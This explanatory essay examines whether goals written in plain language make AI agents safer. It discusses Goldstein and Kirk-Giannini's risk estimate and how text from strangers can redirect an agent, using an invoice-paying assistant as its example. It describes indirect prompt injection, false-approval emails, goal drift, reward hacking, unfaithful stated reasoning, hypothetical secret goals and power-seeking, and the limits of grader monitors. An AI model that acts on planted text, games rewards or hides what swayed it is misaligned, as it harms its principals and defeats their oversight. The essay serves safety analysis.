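# Redirection of AI agents' written goals by text they encounter

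## How an agent's goal comes to be a piece of text, and how other text reaches it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, often with the power to open files, search the web, send messages or move money. For many agents, someone types the goal in ordinary language, and the program includes that text in the model's input each time the model chooses a next step. The model also reads material the agent finds while it works, such as web pages, documents and messages from strangers, and this material sometimes changes what the agent does. Redirection is a change of this kind that goes against the intent of the agent's principal, the person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow.

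Some philosophers argue that agents with written goals are safer than agents whose goals came from training. Their critics reply that other text can overwrite a written goal. Much of the disagreement depends on a few facts about how these programs work.

### Language models and language agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers train a network with hundreds of billions of weights on web-scale text to predict the next word. Further training makes the model answer questions and follow instructions. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted into whole numbers. It receives a sequence of tokens, produces a continuation and stops. It keeps nothing between calls,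 so a fact from an hour ago can affect the next output only if the surrounding program puts that fact back into the input. All the text the model reads when it produces an output is called its context.

A language agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly to observe, plan and act towards a goal stated in ordinary language. (Kenton and colleagues used "language agent" more narrowly, for a system that can only output text.) In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex because it does most of the thinking. Sentences stored in one or more files serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program around the model determines which of those sentences the model reads, and when.

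An AI office assistant at a medium-sized firm might be instructed to pay invoices that the finance manager has approved. That instruction is its written goal, and the firm is its principal. Its tools, which are functions that the program runs when the model calls them, let it read the firm's mailbox, look up approvals and send payments. It also keeps a file of notes on suppliers from week to week. Suppliers email their invoices, so the mailbox has to accept mail from outside, and anyone with the address can write to it.

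### Goals in the weights and goals in words

The firm could in principle train a network to pay invoices well instead. In deep learning, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, engineers write a mathematical function that encodes the goal, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights until it scores well on that function. The goal or disposition that training leaves in the network is a trained objective, and it isn't written down as a sentence that the firm could read or edit.

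Training of this kind can fail in two well-documented ways. In reward misspecification, the function rewards something other than what the designers wanted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their example from Popov and colleagues (2017), who wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. In goal misgeneralisation, the function may be good, but the network learns an aim that coincides with the intended one only under training conditions. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys. In an environment with few chests and many keys, a trained agent pursued the keys as well. During training, picking up keys had been a reliable step towards opening chests, so the reward had encouraged both.

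With a language agent, somebody writes "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and leaves the rest to the model's command of English and common sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini build their safety argument on this difference. It is easy to overstate, because the model acts on the sentence out of a habit, learned in training, of acting on sentences of that kind in that position. *A Trembling House of Cards?* (Mo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent's memory into working memory, which is the model's current input, and long-term memory, which includes both an external database and the model's own weights. On that division, the written goal has to be in working memory to have any effect, and the habit of obeying it lies in the weights.

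### One cycle of an agent

Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, is a well-documented example of a present-day agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains step by step how it runs, and the invoice assistant could work the same way.

The program starts by assembling an input that begins with standing instructions, called the system prompt. Codex puts a system message from OpenAI's server first, then the definitions of the available tools, then the instructions that come with the agent. It then adds a note on file and network permissions, any standing instructions the user has saved, and a description of the local environment. InfoQ's (2026) account of the same design includes among these inputs AGENTS.md, a file in which a software project keeps notes for agents. The user's request comes last. For the invoice assistant, the order would be the rule about approved invoices,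 the tools, the notes on suppliers, and then perhaps a request to deal with the morning's post.

The program turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, and the model continues it with either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool. Suppose the model requests the newest email. It cannot open the email itself, so the program fetches the message, adds its text to the end of the sequence and calls the model again. The model now processes everything from the system prompt to the stranger's email as a single input and produces the next step, perhaps a request to look up an approval. The program adds the result of that request too, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user and requests no more tools.

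Bolin points out that each input begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Nothing drops out as the agent works, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. But every model has a limit on how many tokens it can handle at once, so when a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the long list of items with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far. In an early version, the new input was a summary written by the model, which replaced both the user's requests and the tool results. The program also reads the file of notes that an agent saves for later sessions (its persistent memory) and adds the contents to the input.

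### What the labels do

The program does label each item with a role, which indicates who is supposed to have supplied it and how much weight its content should have. OpenAI's guide to the message format of its downloadable gpt-oss models lists the roles in falling order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. (In this format the developer message holds what is usually called the system prompt.) In principle, then, the firm's rule in the invoice case outranks the stranger's email, because the rule arrives as a developer message and the email as a tool result.

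A label is a few more tokens in the same sequence. In the gpt-oss format, token number 200006 opens a message and is followed by the name of the role, another marker, the text and a closing marker. In OpenAI's worked example, about the weather in San Francisco, the model has to answer from a single string that holds the system message, the tool definitions, the user's question, the model's own note that it needs a lookup, the lookup request and the result. The provider's software, not the sender of an email, controls the markers. But nothing in the machinery forces the model to give words after the tool label less weight than words after the developer label. The gpt-oss models learned that ranking in training, and OpenAI warns that they will not work correctly in any other format. They follow the ranking only as far as training has taught them to.

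In conventional payment software, by contrast, a programmer writes the approval rule as code, and the software stores or displays the body of an email as data but never executes it. The firm may also keep the assistant's goal in a file on its server and lock that file against changes. But the lock doesn't protect the copy of the goal that the model reads when it chooses a step, which is in the same sequence as the email.

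*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how well the convention holds. It covered nine models, state of the art at the time but now old, and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for telling instructions from data. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message fell short too. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of newer models. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label a passage carried. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the model. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning with the correct labels,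 83 per cent with no labels, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words, so the score depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the labels.

The gardening conversation is one case on one small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. In one, user-style text under a tool label registered as about 88 per cent user and 9 per cent tool. The office assistant's situation is similar. It has to distinguish a finance manager's routine transfer request from a stranger's potentially disastrous one, partly by a label that has little influence on its internal representation of who is speaking.

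Labels and training still give some protection in practice. When Ye and colleagues tested agents with a standard type of command planted in a web page, most of the models obeyed it in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, and the weakest did so in 26 per cent. They suspect that models resist because they have memorised familiar attacks, and do not really perceive where the text came from. This explanation fits well with the finding that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier detected the least confusion about roles to 70 per cent where it detected the most.

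Instructions and data do not have to share a channel. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that an ordinary model gives a word the same initial numerical representation whether it belongs to an instruction or to data, and proposes an architecture that rotates the representation of data so that the two differ from the start.

### A goal among the memories

The agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use as their main example mix goals with everything else more than Codex does. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a simulated town called Smallville with twenty-five characters, all run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each character starts as a paragraph of description, which the program splits at the semicolons and stores as the character's first memories. From then on, the program records everything that happens to the character in a memory stream, a time-stamped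 list in plain English.

The stream holds three sorts of entry. Observations record events, for instance that the refrigerator is empty. Reflections are generalisations. Two or three times a game day, once recent events add up to enough importance, the program hands the model the hundred latest records, gets it to draw conclusions about the character from them, and stores the conclusions. Plans set out what the character will do, where and for how long. When a character has to act, the program scores every entry by the sum of three numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

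score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency decays with each game hour since the program last retrieved the entry, importance is the model's own rating from 1 to 10, and relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the present situation. The highest-scoring entries that fit go into the prompt. The formula scores a purpose the same way as any other entry, such as a remark about the refrigerator.

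Goals in this town are memory entries like any other. Park and colleagues gave a café owner called Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and two game days later twelve other characters knew about it and five turned up. Other characters suggested additions to the party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and Isabella rarely refused, though the ideas did not fit her own interests. Over time her interests shifted to match, and when asked she said she was very interested in literature. No one was attacking her, and Park and colleagues attributed the change to the underlying model's training in following instructions, which seemed to make the characters too cooperative. They also raised, but did not test, the possibility of "memory hacking", in which a conversation persuades an agent that something happened when it did not.

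Isabella's turn to literature is an anecdote from a game, and the model behind it is long out of date, but the design is still taught. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text, presents it with a short file on each character's traits and way of life, which goes into every prompt to anchor the character's behaviour. This file, which is close to a system prompt, guarantees that the goal is always present but does not control what other text appears with it.

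### Text from strangers

Early work on prompt injection generally assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this assumption fails when an application fetches text on its own, because an attacker can plant text where the application will find it, without direct access to the victim's system. They called this indirect prompt injection. If a model may treat anything it reads as an instruction, they argued, letting it read untrusted text carries the same kind of risk as running untrusted code.

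Greshake and colleagues showed such attacks working against Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on GPT-4, against code-completion tools, and against test applications of their own. The harms they catalogued include theft of a user's data, distorted summaries, fraud, and injections that persist from one session to the next or spread from one user to another. An attacker can plant text on a public page for a search to retrieve, or send it straight to the target, for instance by email to an assistant that processes a mailbox. They had already considered assistants that read mail, look up personal data and send mail in response. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attacks could work in products people were using, but they did not report how often the attacks would succeed.

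The invoice assistant has to read its mail to do its job, so a stranger's message reaches the model through the same route the firm set up for its suppliers. This is true whether the message tries to give the assistant a new task or only to make an unapproved invoice look approved.

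## The case that written goals make agents safer

The firm with the invoice assistant wrote the assistant's goal as a sentence because that was easy. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think writing goals down is also safer, though they have much more powerful systems in mind. Their 2023 paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans towards a wide range of goals. They argue that humanity is much less likely to lose control of AGI if people build it as a language agent. They think the rise of language agents should lower a reasonable person's estimate of that risk by about a factor of ten.

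Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are concerned with existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. They estimate only the probability of a misalignment catastrophe, which happens because humans lose control of an AI system. Their estimate excludes malicious actor catastrophes, which humans cause by deliberately using an AI system.

### The estimate they start from

The framework comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He worries about power-seeking. Money, computing resources and not being switched off are useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner with a bad objective has a reason to acquire them against people's wishes. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. His opening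 premises are that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that AGI arrives, and they restate the other four:

1. It will be much harder to build AGI systems with an acceptably low probability of seeking power than to build systems that perform similarly but lack this property.
2. Some AGI systems will meet inputs that cause them to seek power.
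3. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity.
4. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave proposition 1 a probability of 0.4. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power on any input, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well on the inputs it actually gets. He gave proposition 2 a probability of 0.65. His version also requires the power-seeking to do serious damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth, and his doubts were mostly about whether people would let things go that far after smaller accidents. He gave proposition 3 a probability of 0.4, because a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the end of human control. He gave proposition 4 a probability of 0.95. The product of the four is 0.0988, or about 10 per cent.

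Carlsmith called these numbers unstable and asked readers not to give them much weight. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. That estimate allows for the chance that nobody builds such systems, so his estimate given AGI must have been higher. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore start from his older, more optimistic figure of 10 per cent.

### Why a sentence beats a reward

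Amodei and Clark (2016) described a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. Designers reward useful steps along the way because an agent rewarded only for winning may have trouble working out which of its many moves helped. But the learning process optimises whatever earns the reward, with no information that the targets are only a means to finishing the race.

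Human judges don't reliably fix this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an agent that was meant to learn to grasp a ball and was rewarded when people approved. Instead, it learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball, which fooled the people assessing it.

The designer of a language agent can write "Try to win the race", and the agent has no reason to drive in circles, because its model can tell what a race is. GPT-4, the leading model when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote, can likewise tell that flipping a Lego brick over is a bad way to stack it. The hard step in the older method was turning what the designer wanted into a formula, and they think language agents skip that step entirely.

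Their argument about goal misgeneralisation is more interesting, because better formulas would not solve that problem. They treat the case of the keys and chests as an example of a general pattern, in which agents tend to end up wanting the means to a rewarded goal for their own sake. Keys are harmless, but power is a means to nearly everything, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that an agent that can't tell means from ends might come to want power for its own sake. A language agent that knows keys open chests, by contrast, will plan to collect only as many keys as it has chests to open.

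Training also can't teach an agent which of two features matters if they always occur together. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It tended to go for the gem, though nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. In a third experiment, an agent trained to find cheese learned to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese usually was, even though the researchers had sometimes put it elsewhere during training. Colour and shape have different words, so a designer can tell a language agent which one matters even if the two always occurred together in its training.

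Carlsmith had already raised a difficulty that this doesn't fully answer. He expected advanced systems to understand what people want, and thought the hard part would be getting them to pursue it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this worry in which a future model, "GPT-10", has developed its own goals and secretly serves them through the plans it writes for a Valentine's Day party. They answer that the model doesn't know its outputs drive an agent, and that because its weights don't change while the agent runs, it would have to keep any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The claim about what the model knows has aged badly, since an agent such as Codex gives its model a list of the tools it can use at the start of every input. The claim about memory has held up better.

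### Reasons that people can read

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also care about whether people can understand why a system acts as it does. They contrast language agents with Gato, a single network that learned to handle text, images and games, and that has nothing resembling beliefs or desires that could explain its behavior. They also mention the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in an important match. Live commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. A system that finds strategies like that is hard to predict and might be hard to beat in a conflict.

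A language agent keeps its goal and its plan as sentences. Proponents concede that the network that writes the plan is as opaque as any other, but point out that nobody can read a person's neurons either. We still explain what people do by their reasons, and the law relies on such explanations when an employer has to explain a hiring decision. Proponents suggest asking GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, and think its answers would reliably track how it would change the plan if circumstances changed.

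Their estimate depends heavily on this readability. People can write constraints such as "Do not harm humans" into the agent's instructions. If an agent starts planning to gain power, the plan is in plain language, so people could detect it and disable the agent, perhaps with the help of AI systems less capable than the agent.

### From 10 per cent to 1.9 or 0.05

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents reduce the probability of propositions 1 and 3 "very substantially" and that of proposition 2 "moderately", and do not change that of proposition 4. They try two ways of quantifying these reductions. In the bolder version, a very substantial reduction divides the probability by ten and a moderate one divides it by two. In the more cautious version, the reductions are 50 per cent and 25 per cent respectively.

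| Proposition | Carlsmith | Bolder version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe systems are much harder to build | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2. Some systems meet inputs that set off power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| 3. The power-seeking disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 4. This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

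The bolder version cuts the risk by a factor of 200 and the cautious one by a little over five, so the result depends heavily on what "very substantially" means. They offer the figures as illustrations and say they find it hard to assign precise probabilities here.

The figures also include a forecast that people will build language agents rather than something else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected this because such agents are more capable than their rivals, easier to use and easier to understand, and because their safety would attract investment. That forecast looks good so far. They advise anyone who invests in agents to choose language agents, but they don't recommend building more capable agents as such, and they allow that it may be safer to build no agents at all.

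### Herd's case for instructions

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd argues that the central goal of the first AGI should be to do what its principal tells it. The alternative is to give it human values and let it act on them, but nobody knows how to specify those values precisely enough. An agent that follows instructions only has to learn what people usually mean by what they say, and Herd estimates that current models already get this right more than 90 per cent of the time.

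Herd compares such an agent to a good employee. If the boss asks for more sales of one product, the employee won't get them by taking customers from the firm's other products. If the boss wants a European division, the employee presents possible plans before committing any money. Even when quite sure that the boss needs a holiday, the employee asks before arranging one. The agent's goal covers what its principal has said, is saying now and will say in future, so it shouldn't do anything that would keep new instructions from reaching it, including an instruction to stop. He thinks this gives his proposal most of the advantages of corrigibility, which is an agent's readiness to let its principal correct, change or stop it.

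The principal can then use the agent's obedience to improve its obedience. Herd would instruct the agent to tell the truth, check before doing anything consequential and review the likely consequences of its plans. He would also ask it how it would interpret various commands, and would repeat all this as it became more capable. He thinks that if the agent is even roughly inclined to do as it's told, people can correct the remaining errors as they go.

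A language agent's prompt is the natural place to state its role, whose instructions it follows and when it must ask. The program gives the model this text at every step, while other influences come and go, so it may well be the strongest single influence on what the agent does. Developers can combine it with further training and outside checks.

Herd acknowledges that ordering an already deceptive agent to be honest won't make it so. He also acknowledges that an agent that takes instruction-following to an extreme might get rid of its principal after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it. He thinks the approach needs months or years between roughly human-level and superhuman AI, and he suspects that a pause in development would be wiser.

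### What the argument assumes about inputs

The good employee in Herd's argument can recognize the boss's voice, but a language agent has to rely on a label to tell whose words it is reading, and Ye and colleagues found that this label may barely register inside the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument requires a similar ability to tell who is speaking, though this is less obvious because they say so little about where an agent's text comes from.

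Carlsmith defines an input more explicitly, as any information a system receives through the channels its designers intended, such as the text of a prompt. He excludes direct interference with the weights, since a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could end that loyalty. A stranger's email to the invoice assistant is clearly an input, because the firm connected the mailbox on purpose. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if its objectives never make it misbehave on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if they never do so on the inputs it will actually receive.

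Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini instead use "fully aligned" to mean having an acceptably low *probability* of seeking power. That probability depends on which inputs the agent receives and how often. The designers of a simulated town can more or less know this in advance, but if an agent accepts messages from anyone, its inputs are partly determined by whoever decides to write to it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the agent's architecture enforces the role of each stored sentence, so a stored desire works as a desire and a stored belief as a belief. But the program controls only which sentences the model reads, not how much weight the model gives them. The invoice assistant's goal can stay intact while the model accepts an email's claim that the finance manager approved a payment over the phone. Inspecting the goal file would not reveal the problem.

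In Smallville, the main example used by proponents of written goals, Isabella's interests drifted towards her neighbours', which shows that an agent's goals can be redirected without an attacker. The written record still has some use in such cases, because if the assistant's plan mentions approval by phone, a person who reads the plan can ask who phoned.

**Unbiased prompts.** That advantage depends on the plan mentioning what swayed the model. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes left this out of their stated reasoning. If a user said he thought the answer was (B) but was curious what the model thought, the model might argue for (B) without mentioning the user's remark. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons not to worry much about this. They write that the models in language agents "would not be given biased prompts", and they report that GPT-4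 didn't make the mistake when they tried similar prompts on it.

The first reason holds only for the part of the prompt that the firm writes. The program adds each email to the same sequence, so when the model plans its next step, its prompt also includes any opinions the supplier has expressed. The remark in Turpin's experiment was an opinion, not an attack or an instruction, and business emails often contain opinions about what the other party has agreed to pay. If such a remark can change a plan without leaving a trace in it, then reading plans is a weaker safeguard than the argument needs, and much of the reduction in proposition 3 depends on that safeguard.

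The second reason is better, because newer models might not be swayed, but this is an empirical claim and the paper gives no figures for the check on GPT-4. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, is doubtful. He argues that training gives models shallow dispositions to be helpful, honest and harmless but no real ability to weigh these against each other when they conflict, so a model tends to follow whichever one its input makes most prominent. If he's right, other text can outweigh a written constraint such as "Do not harm humans". He responds directly to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that language agents inherit the weaknesses of their models, and that people can also plant text in the web pages the agents read. Most of his evidence comes from users who attack a chatbot directly, so it applies to agents by analogy.

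Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider inputs that nobody planned for. They imagine a language agent running a deep-sea mining submersible, out of contact with any human, that finds an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that its mining harms. They think the agent could reason about the creatures under a description such as "new lifeform". They admit there is a real danger that it would keep mining, but say that a human might do the same and that the agent would at least leave a readable account of its reasons. Because this case is so extreme, they expect their answers to carry over to more ordinary ones.

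I don't see how they carry over to the mailbox, and the reason is simple.

The submersible's surroundings are unfamiliar, but nobody there is writing to the agent. A false invoice is dangerous because it looks familiar, so an agent that copes well with everything new on the seabed could still believe a plausible email.

**Fewer bad inputs.** Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini halve proposition 2, in the bolder version, because they expect language agents to seek power on fewer possible inputs. Suppose that a share *p* of all inputs would set off power-seeking, and that agents handle *n* inputs drawn at random. The chance of meeting at least one bad input is

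1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of at least one bad input in 10,000 is about 1 per cent, and halving *p* halves it. With ten million inputs the chance is 99.995 per cent, and halving *p* only lowers it to 99.3 per cent. Proposition 2 is about whether *some* AGI system meets a bad input, so ten million seems the more relevant number. To bring the chance back to 1 per cent, *p* would have to fall about a thousandfold. Language agents might achieve that, but anyone making the argument would have to show that they do.

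The formula also assumes that inputs arrive at random, but someone trying to redirect an agent searches for inputs that work. Their success depends on how hard a bad input is to find, which can stay the same even as the number of bad inputs falls.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest guarding against a model with aims of its own by having a second model, such as GPT-4, grade each plan for how well it serves the goal and how dangerous it is. If a plan failed, the system would automatically stop the agent, and people would investigate its model. This would also help against some redirection. If an agent whose goal is to pay approved invoices planned to forward the firm's mailbox to an unknown address, a grader that knows the goal should reject the plan.

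A plan to pay an invoice that the assistant wrongly believes the manager approved is harder to catch, because it would serve the goal if the belief were true. A grader that sees only the plan has no basis for rejecting it, and one that also reads the email sees the same false claim. The grader needs evidence from another source, such as a record of approvals that outsiders can't write to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest running ten copies of the model and acting only when all ten recommend the same plan. That should filter out occasional errors, but it does less against a misleading email that all ten have read.

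## The case that written goals open a new route to dangerous behaviour

Ten copies of a model can all believe the same false email, and the invoice assistant can pay a stranger while its goal still reads exactly as the firm wrote it. Critics of written goals think this points to a weakness in the whole approach. If one sentence can steer an agent, other sentences can too, and the firm doesn't write all the sentences its agent reads. In steps, the objection runs like this:

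1. A written goal guides an agent only when the model reads it.
2. The model reads text from the environment in the same way, as part of the same context.
3. Nothing outside the habits that the model learned in training marks which text has authority.
4. To be useful, an agent has to read what other people write.
5. So anyone who can write where the agent reads can change what the agent in effect pursues.
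6. To change a trained objective, by contrast, someone needs access to the training.
7. So written goals open a route to dangerous behaviour that trained objectives don't.

No single author seems to have published the argument in this form. Security researchers have argued for steps 1 to 5, usually without asking whether a trained objective would do better. That comparison matters only to someone choosing between written goals and trained objectives, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are.

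### What holds for present agents, and what is a guess

Steps 1 and 2 describe how current programs such as Codex work. The model receives the goal and the stranger's email in one sequence and has no other access to either. Designers could build agents differently, so the steps may not hold for every possible agent. Training also gives the model dispositions, including a tendency to refuse some requests, so altering the written goal doesn't make the agent willing to do anything.

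The claim that only learned habits mark authority also fits current systems well. Ye and colleagues cite studies that moved instructions from one role to another and found that the model's output often stayed the same. The model may fail to identify who is speaking, or it may identify the speaker but not follow the ranking of speakers. Ye and colleagues examined the models' internals, and their evidence points to the first explanation. In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that the usual remedies also give attackers new targets. If developers rank the speakers, attackers can claim a high rank, and if developers add a second model as a check, attackers can target that model too. They conclude only that the problem "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" (large language models).

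They also defend step 4. An agent is valuable because it can use information from across the web, but that access also exposes it to whoever writes there. The firm could reduce this exposure by accepting mail only from a list of known suppliers, and the assistant would still be worth having. But a known supplier can lie or lose control of its mailbox.

Step 5 follows only if the model's habits also fail often enough against people who are looking for failures. A bank teller, too, has only training and habit to rely on when a stranger claims to be the manager, and most tellers don't hand over the money. The evidence that present agents' habits do fail often enough is fairly strong. The standard planted commands that Ye and colleagues tried mostly failed, but planted text that the models mistook for a more trusted speaker made agents leak a file in 56 to 70 per cent of attempts, depending on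 the model. In August 2025, Schneier wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier on Security), "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." An agent can resist most attacks and still not be secure in his sense, because an attacker who succeeds once in fifty attempts may be able to make fifty attempts.

The claim that this will hold for AGI is a conjecture. A much more capable model might recognise its principal as reliably as a good clerk does, or engineers might give instructions a separate channel, but attackers will also have more capable models. The critics are extrapolating from today's agents to much more powerful ones, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did when they reasoned from GPT-4 and the residents of Smallville.

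Step 6 is the weakest step as it stands, and Schneier's own words are evidence against it. He applies his warning to any AI that may encounter "untrusted training data or input", which includes training data as well as incoming email. He and Raghavan describe attackers who plant text on pages that developers are likely to collect for training, and who exploit the result years later. On that account, "access to the training" may require no more than a public web page. The attacker would have to wait for the next model and hope that the text had the intended effect, whereas an email to the assistant can work the same morning. The defensible version of step 6 is that redirecting a trained objective is slower and less certain than redirecting a written one, by a margin that would have to be measured.

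### Three ways to bend one goal

What an agent "in effect pursues" (step 5) can change in at least three ways. In each case below, the assistant's goal is to pay invoices that the finance manager has approved.

**Replacement.** An email contains a task addressed to the assistant, and the assistant takes it on. It stops working through the invoices and forwards the firm's mailbox to an outside address. Most research on prompt injection studies this kind of redirection. The file that holds the goal is unchanged, but the assistant's actions no longer match it. A person or a second model that compares each step with the goal has a good chance of catching the attack, provided the comparison happens before the mail goes out.

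**Reinterpretation.** The assistant keeps its task, and a false claim changes what seems to serve it. An email might state that the finance manager approved the invoice by phone. A little arithmetic shows why the goal can stay fixed while the conduct changes. Suppose that, by the firm's lights, paying an approved invoice is worth 1, paying an unapproved one is worth −20, and holding an invoice back is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the manager approved the invoice, paying is better than holding when

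*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 20 > 0

which works out to *p* above 20/21, or about 0.95. With no word from the manager the assistant might put *p* at 0.5, and paying would then be worth −9.5. If the email raises *p* to 0.97, paying is worth 0.37, and the assistant pays. The three values express the goal, and they are the same before and after. The figures are invented, and a real agent does no such sum, but any agent that acts on a goal in the light of its beliefs can go wrong through the beliefs alone.

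Inspecting the assistant's records finds nothing wrong because they accurately describe what the assistant believes it is doing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that people can determine an agent's goal by looking at its beliefs and desires. Here, the goal file contains the firm's own sentence, and the plan shows an approved invoice followed by a payment, as it should. The belief that the manager approved by phone may well be recorded too, but the only way to find out whether it is true is to ask the manager.

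Schneier and Raghavan's essay takes its title from a model of air combat in which a pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Physics constrained a pilot's radar returns, so fooling them took stealth or jamming. An agent's observations are mostly text, and Schneier and Raghavan write that "Text can claim anything".

Lies about the facts do little to support step 7, because a false report would also mislead a human clerk, or an agent with a trained objective that acted on what it read. Lies about what the goal means support it better. For example, an email might claim that, under a new arrangement, an order number counts as approval. This wouldn't affect conventional payment software, which checks for approval in a database. Nor would it change how a network trained to pay invoices had learned to recognise approved ones, however poorly it did so. But a language agent works out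 what "approved" means each time it plans, so the email can change its interpretation.

**Goal drift.** An agent can gradually depart from its assigned goal without anyone lying to it. Suppose the finance manager approves every invoice from one supplier, usually a day late. The assistant notes that this supplier's invoices always go through. Some weeks later it reads that note and adds that it needn't chase the manager about them. By the spring it pays them on arrival. Each note was a reasonable reading of the one before, and the goal still mentions approval, but the assistant now pays invoices that the manager would approve, without waiting for the approval. In the Smallville simulation, the agent Isabella acquired a taste for literature in much the same way, through a series of friendly suggestions that she didn't turn down.

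An attacker could exploit the assistant's drift by sending small, genuine invoices for months and then a large false one. Unlike a false claim about a phone call, drift leaves a trail in the assistant's notes. Each note looks harmless alone, but someone who compared January's notes with April's would see the drift. Drift can also happen when a program shortens a long conversation and the summary omits a qualification, such as an instruction to hold one supplier's payments until a dispute is over.

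### The same feature on both sides

The fact that agents can be tricked is, by itself, only a reason for care. Firms don't stop hiring people who can read because some employees fall for false invoices. But the critics make a further point about the feature that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on.

Where training leaves a goal ambiguous, they write, "you can just tell a language agent whether to care about color or shape." This saves a great deal of work for the firm, and also for a stranger who wants to change the goal. A similar problem arises in their example of the chests and keys, where the language agent avoids hoarding keys because someone has "informed" it that they are useful for opening chests. If a stranger informs it instead, the agent will plan around what the stranger says. Explanations could neither fix the trained agent that kept picking up useless keys nor make it worse.

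Schneier and Raghavan claim that a model's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language is inseparable from its vulnerability. They compare it to oncogenes, where normal growth and cancer use the same machinery, and say of the vulnerability that "it's the feature working correctly". If they are right, the same property makes it easy to give an agent a goal and easy to take that goal away, and the safety argument includes only the benefits of that property.

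"Inseparable" may be too strong, though. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument requires an agent that follows plain-language instructions from its *principal*. Attackers exploit an agent's willingness to follow such instructions from *anyone*, or from anyone who sounds like the principal. Good employees have the first property without much of the second. Current models have both because, as Ye and colleagues found, they judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. Engineers who could separate the two properties would answer most of the objection and keep the advantages of written goals.

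### Who has pressed it

Few philosophers seem to have made this objection in print. Millière comes closest, but he mentions language agents and planted web pages only as one illustration of a broader claim that the models' values are shallow.

In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) grants that language agents are easier to align with human intentions, but points out that some humans have terrible intentions. If anyone can set an agent's goal in ordinary language, terrorists and criminal gangs who can't program can too. He thinks even readability could help them. An organisation that wanted AI to help build a biological weapon might hold back for fear of an error, but go ahead if it could read the system's reasoning. He concludes that language agents may well do more harm than good, though he admits that this part is speculative.

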